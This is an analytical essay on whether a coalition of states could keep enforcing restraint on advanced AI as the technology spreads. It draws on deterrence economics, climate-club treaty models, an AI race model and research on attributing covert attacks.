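# Coalitions that enforce technological restraint when many actors hold advanced AI

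## What a restraint coalition does and how the spread of AI could weaken it

A restraint coalition is a group of states that gives up a dangerous technology and penalizes outsiders who pursue it. Most treaties, by contrast, bind only the states that sign them. The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the closest existing example, but it fits the definition imperfectly because the five recognized nuclear powers kept their own weapons while working to stop others from getting them.

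No such coalition exists for artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military AI decisions, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). These steps fall far short of an agreement to forgo a technology, and even further short of one to punish third parties that refuse to forgo it.

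Here, an outsider is a state, firm or group that has not accepted the coalition's limits. A violator is any actor, member or outsider, that develops what the coalition forbids. A patron is a state that shields a violator through trade, aid, technology or diplomatic protection. The question is whether a coalition could keep penalizing violators for decades while advanced AI spreads to more and more actors, a process called diffusion.

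### The penalties

The mildest penalty is to withhold inputs. It works best at a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers control and that a developer cannot easily replace. During the Cold War, a Western committee called CoCom coordinated limits on technology transfers to the Soviet bloc. Supplies of advanced AI chips could be limited in a similar way today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that the Dutch firm ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the best chips require, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of those chips.

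A coalition can go beyond denial to economic sanctions, sabotage and force. MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, proposes starting with sanctions, then moving to cyber operations against the project, and finally seizing or disabling its hardware. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as precedents. These precedents are mixed, since North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

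Strategists divide measures that enforce restraint into punishment and denial, a distinction that the Atlantic Council (2021) draws from the literature on war. Punishment threatens an adversary with penalties, while denial makes the forbidden act infeasible or unlikely to succeed. A coalition would use both, but it can punish a violator only if it can identify one, and denial works only if the violator cannot get a necessary input elsewhere.

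Software is hard to withhold. The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on anything people can easily copy. That lesson applies only partly to AI, because a trained model is a file but the chips it needs are physical and scarce.

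Denial can also hurt the side that imposes it. In June 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the US Department of Commerce sent the developer Anthropic an export control directive covering two of its strongest models. Anthropic said the directive required it to cut off everyone who was not a US national. It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

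### Two things a coalition might restrain

The restrained technology could be AI itself. The coalition would then forbid models above some level of capability. Most designs do this by limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, because the facilities needed for large training runs are hard to hide. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized processors, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), depends on facilities of that size being hard to hide.

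The coalition might instead forbid something that AI helps outsiders make, such as an engineered pathogen. An outsider could then use an existing model rather than train one, and Barnett estimates that running it takes a single cluster of a few processors. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it, the outsider doesn't even need an account with a supplier. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that current systems can already help non-experts design dangerous biological agents. Controlling AI chips does little to prevent this, so the coalition has to monitor the laboratory work itself, which far more people can do in far more places.

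If a coalition failed to restrain AI itself, it would permanently face something like the pathogen case. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, nobody can verify that every copy is gone, because ordinary training already spreads copies across many machines. The coalition would have to police any small cluster able to run the model, instead of a modest number of large training sites. Punishing the developer afterwards would not undo this, so the coalition has to act within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to get from what is permitted to the forbidden capability.

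### When an outsider abstains

A simple inequality helps to keep the many considerations in order. It is a simplification made for the present purpose and not a result from the literature. An outsider abstains when

p × L × (1 − s) + C ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the coalition detects the violation and correctly identifies the violator. L is the loss that penalties would inflict, and s is the share of that loss that a patron compensates. C is the cost of independent development (building the technology without inputs that the coalition controls), and G is the gain from having the technology. L, C and G are measured in the same unit, as the outsider values them.

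The logic goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) explains that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. The probability of conviction and the size of the punishment therefore both affect the decision. The closest counterpart for weapons is Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics*, which studies sixteen cases of attempted proliferation in detail. In its account, a state weighs the security benefit of a bomb against the cost of the program. The decision also depends on the threat of a preventive strike and on whether the state has a powerful ally to ward it off.

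The inequality assumes that an outsider is a single calculating actor that is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that halving p and doubling the punishment cancel out for such an actor, but that the probability matters more for one who likes risk, and the crime data he drew on suggested that it does matter more. The inequality also assumes that the gain is certain, although sabotage or a strike may destroy a project before it yields anything. And some actors may put G so high that no penalty could outweigh it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that enough powerful actors would see superintelligence in this way that a coalition would have to make building it impossible, not merely try to deter it. If so, the coalition could rely only on C and physical disruption.

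### Four pressures

The spread of AI affects each term on the left. The term p combines detection (learning that a violation has taken place) with attribution (establishing who committed it). If the coalition notices every violation but identifies the culprit only half the time, p is 0.5. AI's spread lowers p because more actors have the relevant skills, which adds suspects, and more chips are untracked, which gives violators more places to hide. In the model of arms investment in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), the threat of preventive war deters investment and keeps the peace when rivals can see the investment perfectly. When they cannot, a state may be tempted to present the world with a fait accompli, and its rivals may strike on suspicion alone.

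Patrons raise s. Barnett observes that the United States and China are currently both the leading developers of AI and the dominant powers, so an agreement between them could plausibly bring in their allies. If more states acquire advanced AI, or align with neither power, a penalized outsider has more places to turn for trade and technology. But in Debs and Monteiro's account, a powerful ally can also stop a state from getting nuclear weapons, by guaranteeing its security or credibly threatening to abandon it, and a weak state is likely to get them only when its ally will do neither. The effect on s therefore depends on whether the new holders of AI would want to restrain their clients.

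L falls when the coalition loses chokepoints. As long as an outsider depends on the coalition for chips, the coalition can threaten to take away the outsider's data centers and the industries that run on them. Each alternative supplier weakens this threat. A chip industry in China therefore weakens the coalition if China is outside it, but strengthens the coalition if China is a member.

Cheaper development lowers C. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, in the estimates that Barnett collects. That range is very uncertain, but even the low end would matter within a few years. A new chip supplier can lower both C and L, and how to divide the effect between them is partly a matter of convention.

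Some of these pressures are also harder to reverse than others. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to undo, the spread of hardware and chip production as difficult to undo, and weak deterrence and refusal of inspections as reversible, since governments could change their minds. These are one researcher's judgments, but the ordering is sensible, because a government can tighten sanctions later but can't withdraw an algorithm that is already widely known.

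### A worked example

Suppose that G = 100, C = 40, p = 0.8, L = 100 and s = 0.1. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 100 × 0.9 = 72. Adding the cost of development gives 112, which exceeds G, so the outsider abstains. The table changes one term at a time from these values.

| Pressure | Change | Left side | Outsider abstains only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 112 | – |
| Poorer attribution | p from 0.8 to 0.5 | 85 | p is at least about 0.67 |
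| More help from patrons | s from 0.1 to 0.5 | 80 | s is at most 0.25 |
| Lost chokepoints | L from 100 to 60 | 83.2 | L is at least about 83.3 |
| Cheaper development | C from 40 to 10 | 82 | C is at least 28 |

Any one of the four changes breaks restraint on its own because the invented numbers leave a starting margin of only 12. If penalties were twice as heavy (L = 200), the left side would start at 184, and no single change would break restraint (with L now falling from 200 to 120).

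Because p, L and 1 − s multiply, a coalition with a wide margin can survive any one pressure and still fail under two moderate ones. Even with L = 200, poorer attribution together with more help from patrons brings the left side down to 90. C is added to this product. While development costs more than it is worth, the coalition need not punish anyone. As C approaches zero, deterrence depends entirely on penalties, and in the original example L would have to rise from 100 to about 139.

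A coalition can also lower G instead of working only on the left side. Lower-income outsiders might settle for access to supervised computing clusters, which MIRI proposes to offer as a benefit of membership. A good security guarantee also lowers G. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) found that among weak states, only those without ironclad security guarantees decide that nuclear weapons are essential.

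### What members must find worthwhile

All this assumes that somebody imposes the penalties. A member will help enforce them only if the harm its contribution averts, plus whatever it would lose by shirking, at least equals what it spends on monitoring, forgoes in trade and risks in retaliation. A state that expects the others to enforce the penalties has a reason not to take part.

Becker's model suggests how the spread of AI makes enforcement harder. In the model, enforcement costs rise with the probability of conviction and the number of offenses, so maintaining the same probability of conviction costs more when there are more violators. Punishing violators less often but more harshly would reduce enforcement costs, but it works badly for a coalition. A fine costs society almost nothing, because others receive what the offender loses, but sanctions and military strikes are more like prisons,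 which also cost the punisher.

MIRI concedes several of these difficulties. The coalition has to monitor even harmless outsiders, and this burden is heaviest early on, when it has few members and there are many outsiders. Small states have the least intelligence capacity and the most reason to hesitate. Firms in member states may lose business to less constrained competitors and lobby against joining. Most seriously, members that doubt whether they can stop a violator may drop out and join the race. Therefore, once outsiders stop abstaining, enforcement looks less worthwhile to members, and the penalties weaken further.

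### Who holds advanced AI, and what the evidence can show

According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the American frontier in late 2026 is mainly a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, including one trained entirely on Chinese chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the best open-weight model matched a score that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that entry barriers remain high at the frontier but are falling for those who replicate existing capabilities. Such replication increases the number of actors a coalition would have to deal with.

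There is no AI coalition to observe, so the evidence on whether one could last is indirect. Formal models can show whether the outsider's condition and the members' condition can hold together, but they don't supply the actual values, and some leave out relevant actors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence, has only two players, so it cannot include a patron. Experiments show how people punish and retaliate when they are unsure who wronged them, but the stakes are far lower than those states face. Sanctions records come closest to measuring s, though for ordinary trade. Case histories cover every term, but there are very few cases and the terms all change at once. Measurements of AI inputs bear directly on C, but mostly cover a short and unusual period. The record of chip controls is the only test of an AI chokepoint under real pressure, but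 those controls aim to slow a rival, not to enforce a ban that the states imposing them also observe. Treaty designs show what their drafters think enforcement would require, but no state has tried one yet.

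## Formal models of clubs that penalize outsiders

A restraint coalition lasts only if outsiders find it worthwhile to abstain and members find it worthwhile to enforce. Economists have long studied a similar problem in environmental treaties, where every country would like the others to cut pollution while it keeps polluting as before. Their models mostly concern carbon emissions, and not all of the results apply to a dangerous technology.

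### Agreements without penalties

The economist Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no third party can make a sovereign state keep a treaty. An agreement therefore has to enforce itself, which means that a club of k members must meet two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: V_in(k) ≥ V_out(k − 1).
- No outsider gains by joining: V_out(k) ≥ V_in(k + 1).

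V_in and V_out are the payoffs of a member and an outsider, given the size of the club. The first condition uses k − 1 because a country that leaves still benefits from the efforts of the k − 1 members who stay.

Barrett works through an example with ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Each country's payoff is 10Q − 0.125q², where q is the pollution it prevents and Q is the total that all ten prevent. Each unit prevented benefits every country, but the country that prevents it bears the full cost. A country acting alone stops at q = 40, where the cost of one more unit equals its own benefit of 10. Club members also count the benefit to one another, so in a club of k countries each member prevents 40k units.

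| Members | Prevented by each member | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country is willing to join because it gets 4,600 either way. A fourth would get 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so the club stops at three members and captures only about 12 percent of the possible gain. A country that leaves a club of k members gains 200(k − 1)(k − 3), which is 600 at four members and 12,600 at ten.

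Members can punish a country that leaves by preventing less pollution themselves. In a club of ten, one departure lowers each remaining member's effort from 400 to 360. The threat is credible because cutting back serves the remaining members' own interests, but it is too weak to keep any country in the club.

With other cost and benefit functions, a stable club can include many countries, but only when full cooperation would be barely better than no cooperation. This is because when one country leaves a large club, the others lose little, so they have little reason to respond strongly. A mild response deters a country from leaving only if it has little to gain by leaving. Barrett's 1994 article also models countries that meet repeatedly and can renegotiate, and agreements achieve little in that model too.

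### Adding a penalty from outside the game

The remedy is to penalize outsiders in some other way. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) distinguishes internal penalties, such as polluting more when others do, from external penalties, which use an unrelated relationship such as trade. In the ten-country example, an external penalty of 12,600 on a lone outsider would keep all ten countries in the club.

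Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which suspends the obligations until enough states have joined. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that once outsiders face sanctions, each state prefers to join if enough others do, so joining becomes a matter of coordination. If every state joins, none has to restrict trade. The ozone treaty relied on a threat of trade sanctions.

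Nordhaus estimated how large the penalty has to be. Members of the proposed climate club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under 44 regimes, which combine four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. A club counts as stable only if no group of regions would gain by changing their membership together, a stricter test than Barrett's.

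| Carbon price per ton | Tariff | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $12.50 or $25 | About 2–3% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | Unstable, 2.9 on average |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | Unstable, 3.9 on average |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

Higher carbon prices drive regions out of the club because the cost of cooperating rises steeply while the cost of the tariffs does not. Departures also encourage further departures, because fewer members levy the tariff and staying out costs even less. Carbon-intensive economies are the most reluctant to join. South Africa joined in 45 percent of the regimes with tariffs, compared with 88 percent for Canada. A technology coalition would face the same difficulty, since a fixed penalty is least effective against those who expect to gain the most from the forbidden technology.

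Later models are less encouraging about the size of the tariff needed. Bourany (2024) calculates that the best achievable climate club needs a 50 percent tariff and still leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) finds that threatening an embargo can stabilize an agreement, but can also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much countries differ. By contrast, *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, which models global supply chains, finds that every country complies. The club achieves 33 percent of the ideal carbon reduction if the European Union founds it alone, and 68 percent if the United States and China co-found it.

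Nordhaus's model has only one period, so it cannot show whether a club would last for decades. *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dynamic model in which coalitions tend to shrink as temperatures rise, even if they start large.

### When retaliation dissolves the club

Nordhaus assumes that a climate treaty would amend trade law to forbid retaliation. A state that refuses to give up a dangerous technology is unlikely to respect such a rule. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider 2017) instead lets outsiders respond with the same tariff.

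Suppose every tariff costs its target d more than it earns the country imposing it. In a world of N countries, a member of a club of k exchanges tariffs with the N − k outsiders. If it left, it would exchange them with the k − 1 remaining members instead. Staying therefore gives it a trade advantage of d(2k − N − 1). This is negative when the club has fewer than (N + 1)/2 members, so the tariffs give members of a small club a reason to leave.

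Hagen and Schneider use the same form of payoff as Barrett, so their formula applies to the ten-country example. The value of d in the table, 1,500, is invented.

| Members | Gain from leaving, before tariffs | Trade advantage of staying | Net gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −7,500 | −7,500 |
| 5 | 1,600 | −1,500 | −3,100 |
| 7 | 4,800 | 4,500 | −300 |
| 8 | 7,000 | 7,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 12,600 | 13,500 | 900 |

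The club of three is stable without tariffs but dissolves when it imposes them. Tariffs begin to help at six members, but they outweigh the incentive to leave only at eight. Once it reaches eight, the club grows to include every country. A full club is harder to sustain when there are more countries. It requires d to be at least 1,400 with ten countries and 3,400 with twenty, partly because each added country makes the club's joint target more demanding.

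Hagen and Schneider also simulated 15 real-world regions with a detailed trade model. If outsiders retaliate, having no coalition is always a stable outcome, and tariffs strengthen a coalition only if it has well over half of world GDP. In most scenarios, a coalition that was stable without tariffs would collapse if it introduced them. If nearly all the regions had already joined, however, high tariffs could keep them in. The published version, Hagen and Schneider (2021), reports the same GDP threshold and adds that the world may end up worse off even when the coalition grows, because the tariffs distort trade.

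The threshold depends on the two sides being able to hurt each other about equally. A coalition that controls nearly all advanced chips could probably start smaller, since outsiders would struggle to retaliate in kind. It would need broad membership once it lost that control, so recruiting early would be safer.

### Who does the punishing

Even in a large club, each member would rather leave enforcement to the others, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose that sanctioning a violator costs the member that does it 8 and benefits each of the club's ten members by 2. The total benefit of 20 exceeds the cost, but the member that imposes the sanction has a net loss of 6. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006) identifies this problem as a key difficulty in enforcing environmental treaties.

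Barrett argues that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would be most valuable. As the stakes rise, the temptation to defect grows, and deterring it takes a heavier punishment, which usually also does more harm to the punisher.

A possible solution is to punish members that fail to punish. In theory, patient states that expect to keep dealing with one another can sustain almost any agreement this way. Barrett objects that real states renegotiate. After a violation, everyone may prefer to restore normal relations, and a violator that foresees this has little to fear. An agreement between two players can survive renegotiation, but one among three or more may not. When there are more outsiders, members also have more sanctions to divide among themselves and more chances to shirk unnoticed.

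Members could instead choose penalties that cost them little. Such penalties are credible, but they deter outsiders only when the temptation to stay out is small. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* finds that taxing the carbon content of imports, a mild penalty of this type, would deliver only 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon pricing could achieve. Even if penalizing one outsider costs members little, the costs add up when there are dozens.

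Nordhaus proposes a penalty that benefits the countries imposing it, a tariff on imports from nonmembers. A tariff reduces demand for foreign goods and so lowers their price. The importing country's gain rises in proportion to the tariff rate, while its loss from distorted trade rises with the square of the rate, so a small tariff leaves it better off. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States is deciding whether to join a club with a $25 carbon price that the other high-income countries have already joined. Without tariffs, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would bring it a net gain of $44.1 billion. Most of the difference, $36.7 billion, comes from levying tariffs on countries still outside the club, and the other $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the club's tariffs.

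This incentive is fragile. The income disappears as outsiders join, so members that receive it have a reason to keep them out. If the number of outsiders grows instead, members can tax more of them, but more can retaliate, and outsiders can trade with one another. Nordhaus warns that the scheme could endanger the open trading system, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate.

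For AI, the main problem is that tariffs this low are too weak to deter a state that expects decisive power from a new technology. A loss of $15.6 billion was about 0.1% of American output in 2011. Most of the heavier penalties available to a restraint coalition also hurt whoever imposes them.

Paying outsiders to abstain creates free-riding among members, because each would like the others to pay. It also encourages disputes over how to divide the gains. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that split a surplus of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and some majority can overturn any other division in the same way.

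### Total effort and the weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. For some goods the sum matters, but for what he called weakest-link goods, only the smallest contribution counts. If each resident of a low-lying island builds a stretch of the sea wall, for example, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch.

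A climate club can succeed without every region because a ton of emissions prevented in one country offsets a ton emitted in another. In Nordhaus's model, a club with a carbon price of $50 and a tariff of 6 percent leaves out two regions and still achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gain. Restraint on a technology that one actor can use to ruin everyone is a weakest-link good, which means it depends on the least restrained actor, so a ban that left out two capable developers might achieve nothing.

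It also makes the number of outsiders matter far more. Suppose that each outsider able to build the technology has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so each year, independently of the others. With three such outsiders, restraint has a 47 percent chance of lasting 50 years. With ten, the chance falls to 8 percent. These inputs are invented, and real outsiders' decisions would be linked to one another, but a coalition that has to last for decades needs either very few capable outsiders or a very low risk from each.

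A weakest-link good is easier to protect in other respects. Nobody gains by building a low wall in front of their own house, and a state that believes the technology would destroy it too has no reason to build it. Cooperation fails in Barrett's model because everyone is tempted, but here the danger comes from the few who doubt the risk, think they can control it, or accept it for the potential gain. Evidence that changes their minds could be more effective than a tariff, though it would have to convince all of them.

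Punishment also becomes more credible. The countries in Barrett's model respond weakly because one departure does them little harm, but a violation that threatens a state's survival could justify a response that harms the state itself, even if no other state helps. One capable and willing member may then be enough to stop a known violator, which eases the second-order problem. The response still has to come within the breakout time. Members also can't use the model's internal penalty of relaxing their own restraint, because that would add to the danger.

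Nordhaus considers a climate threshold beyond which emissions cause unlimited damage, and suggests that an agreement might withstand one departure but not several countries entering and leaving. Zhu and colleagues find that the threat of climate tipping points makes stable coalitions smaller. In both models, disaster depends on total emissions, so neither describes a violator who can cause it alone. Both suggest, however, that fear of a shared disaster is not enough to hold a large coalition together.

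The need for external penalties and the danger of imposing them while the club is small carry over from climate clubs to AI coalitions, but the participation figures don't. Climate clubs have little trouble identifying whom to penalize, because governments know which countries have joined and where imports come from. By contrast, a tariff can't single out a hidden AI laboratory, and it reaches a non-state group only through the state that hosts it.

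### How the number of competitors affects caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build the first powerful AI that may follow if restraint fails. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams.

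Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises at a rate of 1/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. Lowering safety also adds risk in the cases the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1, so each team is less careful when there are more teams or more enmity.

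The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when e = 0.5 and μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

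This model doesn't let teams abstain and includes no punishment, so it cannot show whether a coalition would last. It does suggest how the coalition's policies might affect a race that began after the coalition broke down. Merging projects lowers the number of teams, n, but penalties may increase enmity, e, and inspections may reveal capabilities that rivals would otherwise have to guess. When teams know all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Withholding chips from outsiders could therefore make the leader more careful by widening its lead, though this benefit would shrink as outsiders caught up.

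## Deterrence when the violator cannot be identified with certainty

A restraint coalition may find signs of a forbidden project without learning whose it is. The United States had this problem in the early 2000s, when hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from its military networks, and it did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) recounts that experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another state that had disguised its involvement.

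Uncertainty about who committed a violation lowers p in the inequality for when an outsider abstains, where p is the chance that the coalition detects a violation and identifies the violator. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that under this uncertainty, one suspect's misconduct also makes the others more willing to violate. They had cyberattacks in mind, but much of their model applies to any violator who can hide among other suspects.

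### A defender who wants to punish only the guilty

The model has n potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which represents all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The defender gains by punishing a guilty suspect and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it punishes only if it is confident enough of the suspect's guilt.

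The defender can go wrong in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each:

- **False alarm:** it perceives an attack when none took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The hackers were working for the party's own Michigan branch, which was simulating a Russian attack.
- **Detection failure:** it misses an attack. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
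- **Misidentification:** it blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Punishing the innocent is unjust, and it also weakens deterrence. A potential violator is deterred only by how much a violation would raise its chance of being punished. In the worked example at the start, the outsider abstained only if p, the probability of punishment, was at least about 0.67. If the coalition punishes 80 percent of violators but also 20 percent of those who abstain, the effective p is only 0.6, and the outsider goes ahead.

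### Why one aggressor makes the others bolder

The defender's confidence follows from Bayes' rule. In a simplified form of the paper's equation, the suspicion that falls on attacker i is

aᵢqᵢ / (a₁q₁ + … + aₙqₙ + f)

Here aᵢ is the rate at which i attacks, qᵢ is the chance that an attack by i would leave the evidence the defender has found, and f is the rate at which such evidence turns up without any attack.

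Suppose that A and B each attack 0.1 times a year, that their attacks look alike, and that there are no false alarms. After an attack, each is 50 percent likely to be responsible. A defender who gains 0.6 by punishing the guilty and loses 0.4 by punishing the innocent needs 40 percent confidence to punish, so it punishes both, knowing that one is innocent. If A's rate rises to 0.3, the probability that B is responsible for a given attack falls to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent, and the defender stops punishing B, although B's behavior has not changed. B can then almost double its own rate before that probability returns to 40 percent and the defender punishes it again.

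Suppose a defender punishes a suspect only when there is at least a 40 percent chance that it carried out the attack. With ten equally likely suspects, the chance for each is 10 percent, so the defender punishes nobody. One of them could attack at almost six times the rate of each of the others and still stay below the threshold. All ten could also increase their attacks equally, and the chance for each would remain 10 percent.

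Evidence that distinguishes between suspects can restore deterrence, but it must be stronger when there are more suspects. The table shows how strong it must be, measured by how many times more likely the evidence is if a particular suspect is guilty than if any one of the others is.

| Equal suspects | Suspicion of each beforehand | Ratio needed for 40% confidence | Ratio needed for 90% confidence |
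|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None | 9 |
| 10 | 10% | 6 | 81 |
| 100 | 1% | 66 | 891 |

A coalition considering sabotage or force would presumably want to be closer to 90 percent certain of the violator's identity. In practice, suspects are rarely equally likely, and the list is short because few states could build a frontier model at present.

Baliga and colleagues think it is a mistake to concentrate on the most notorious suspects, as the US defense strategy of 2018 did with China and Russia. If the defender blamed every attack on one hostile state, a much less hostile one could attack without being punished. The two states therefore end up behaving more alike than their different levels of hostility would suggest.

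The attribution model has only one equilibrium, even though aggression by one attacker encourages aggression by others. Models of crime waves, by contrast, often have two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one lawless, because a rise in crime stretches the police and so encourages more crime. To see why the attribution model differs, suppose it had a second equilibrium with more attacks, and consider the attacker whose attack rate increases by the largest proportion. That attacker would be at least as suspect as before, so it would face at least as much retaliation and would have no reason to attack more. Suspicion depends on how often the suspects attack relative to one another, so they can't all become less suspect at once.

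This is mildly reassuring for a coalition, because a burst of violations should subside once its cause is gone. But the defender in the model never runs short of inspectors, money or political will. A coalition that has to watch many outsiders might run short, and the crime-wave models would then describe it better.

### Better evidence can weaken deterrence

Cutting false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model. If false alarms came at a rate of 0.1 a year in the two-suspect example, each suspect's share would be 33 percent instead of 50, and the defender would punish neither. Catching more attacks also helps if the culprits are always clear, or if the defender can still tell attackers apart as well as before. But the defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it with evidence too weak to punish the attacker, because detecting it weakens the evidence against everyone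 else.

Other improvements can backfire. In one example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran needs to be 75 percent confident of a country's guilt to retaliate against it. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt no longer does, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes Iran less sure who is behind the attacks that look Israeli. In the new equilibrium Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

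Seeking certainty can also weaken deterrence when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. When an alarm sounds and they don't find the snippet, they are more inclined to think the alarm is false. North Korea exploits their hesitation, and its attack rate rises from 25 to 33 percent in the paper's example.

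These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, since an improvement they don't know about can only help the defender. The results still matter for how a coalition spends its money. A monitoring system could make matters worse if it flags hundreds of suspicious purchases without showing who is behind them. It would help to have a system that quickly clears innocent buyers.

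### Deciding on the response in advance

A defender that decides how to respond after an attack weighs only the benefit of punishing the guilty against the risk of punishing the innocent. If it can commit to a response rule beforehand, it also considers the attacks that a tougher rule would prevent. Baliga and colleagues find that under such commitment no attacker attacks more often, and attackers typically attack less.

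However, the best commitment is not tougher after every kind of evidence. In another of their examples, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either strong or ambiguous evidence. With a commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. The ambiguous evidence is equally likely whether or not anyone has attacked, so retaliating after it deters nobody. The firmer response to strong evidence also makes attacks rarer, so a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms.

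A coalition could apply this by agreeing on a standard of proof and a matching penalty before it has a suspect. Members would then also find it harder to bargain the penalty away, which Barrett worried about in environmental treaties. The coalition should direct the extra severity at the suspects whose behavior it would change most. These are suspects who are easy to identify or nearly undecided about whether to violate, and they are not necessarily the most hostile.

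Having a mild penalty available can weaken deterrence, because a defender that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a harsh one, and attackers will anticipate this. Adding a harsher option, however, always strengthens deterrence in the model. These results count somewhat against MIRI's proposal to start with sanctions and escalate. But the model leaves out counter-retaliation, and the risk of it is a large part of the reason to start gently.

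### How far this applies to secret development

The model partly fits when several outsiders have skilled researchers and untracked chips. A missing shipment of processors then casts suspicion on all of them, and a notorious violator draws suspicion away from the others. But in the model, an attack is over by the time the defender responds, whereas developing a forbidden technology can take months or years.

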